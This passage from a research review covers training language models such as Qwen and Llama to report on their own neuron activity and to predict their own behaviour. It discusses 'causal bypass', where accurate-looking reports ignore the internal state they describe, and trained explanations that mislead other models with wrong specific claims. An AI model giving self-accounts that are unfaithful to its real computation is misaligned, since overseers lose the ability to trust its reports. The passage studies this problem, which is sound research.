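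The same advantage could explain the hint results. A copy of Qwen can answer the question while ignoring the hint, then report that answer. This would be useful self-prediction, but it would not require access to how the hint influenced the original answer.

The labels are another weakness, since training rewards a model for repeating them. The researchers examined 100 feature descriptions that the judge had scored 0 and traced 43.5 per cent of these failures to poor labels. In one case the label was "technical terms", while the trained model had correctly described phrases such as "rather than". Training on many examples can average out random labelling mistakes, but it reinforces systematic ones. If a feature that carries spelling information is labelled "short", the model would learn to leave out the spelling. Labels from patching have a different limitation, because a model can correctly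 predict the result of a patch even when that result is misleading about the mechanism.

### Accurate reports that ignore the neuron

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, tested directly whether a report depends on the thing it describes. They trained Llama 3.2 1B to state how active a particular neuron was at a particular word. On new text, the reports closely followed the neuron's real activity. The researchers then replaced that activity with a different value and asked again. For neurons in late layers, at words before the end of the text, the reports had no relation to the new value.

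The model had probably learned to estimate the neuron's activity from the text. For example, if a neuron usually responds to greetings, a model can report high activity at "hello" without reading the neuron's activity. Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass. Reports were more accurate for some neurons in early layers, with correlations of up to 0.86 after the overwriting.

They fixed most of the problem by also overwriting the neuron during training and rewarding the model for reporting the inserted value. This also made reports more accurate on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali, but the ability did not extend to neurons or layers left out of the training. A model trained this way has learned to read particular neurons, which is still far from being able to explain an answer.

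Tang and colleagues call a model's reports faithful only if the model can report both inserted and natural values. A model that reports only the inserted values may just be detecting that something is abnormal, while one that reports only the natural values may be guessing from the text. Atkinson and colleagues' experiments could include a similar check. If a researcher changed the stored weight for ceiling height and both the choices and the reports shifted, the reports would depend on the same preference as the choices.

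### Reports that follow changes in behaviour

A model that had only memorized facts about itself should give outdated reports once its behaviour changes. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to predict how its answers would change without a hint, using labels based on its behaviour before the training. They also penalized changes in its behaviour, but the behaviour still changed somewhat, so some labels became wrong. In those cases, the trained model's predictions matched its current behaviour 79 per cent of the time. The figure was 82 per cent for moral judgements about people's stories and 63 per cent for refusals. Without the penalty, the predictions matched the old behaviour better.

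When all the labels came from Llama, which agreed with Qwen's own labels on only 53 per cent of questions, the accuracy of Qwen's predictions fell from 88 to 69 per cent. The predictions still matched Qwen's behaviour better than they matched Llama's, so imitating the labels can't explain the result.

Guo and colleagues also patched activations at many layers and words, and measured the effects on the answer and on the prediction. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. Some correlation would arise anyway because both tasks share the same question, but the difference between the models suggests that training linked the two computations more closely. The model could still be making its prediction by working out the answer without the hint and reporting it.

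Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage on more varied behaviour. They trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether edits to a prompt would change a response. The training worked and carried over to hints and to conversations from a different source. But a model trained on the other's behaviour predicted it as well as the other model predicted its own behaviour. I think differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement. A model can easily work out a one-letter answer to a question with the hint removed, but not how often a particular mistake would appear in a long response.

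Two other papers leave the same question open. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that training raised the correlation between predicted and actual influences from near zero to over 0.66. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains models to describe behaviour they have learned, but leaves testing whether they do so through privileged access to future work.

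Predicting the result of an edit is also easier than giving a reason, because the question already names the possible cause. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write open-ended explanations, with mixed results. After training, a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly credited hints 68 per cent of the time, up from 59 per cent, but the 8-billion-parameter model did not improve. On other behaviour, the trained models' explanations helped weak models predict what would happen, but misled strong ones with specific claims that were often wrong.
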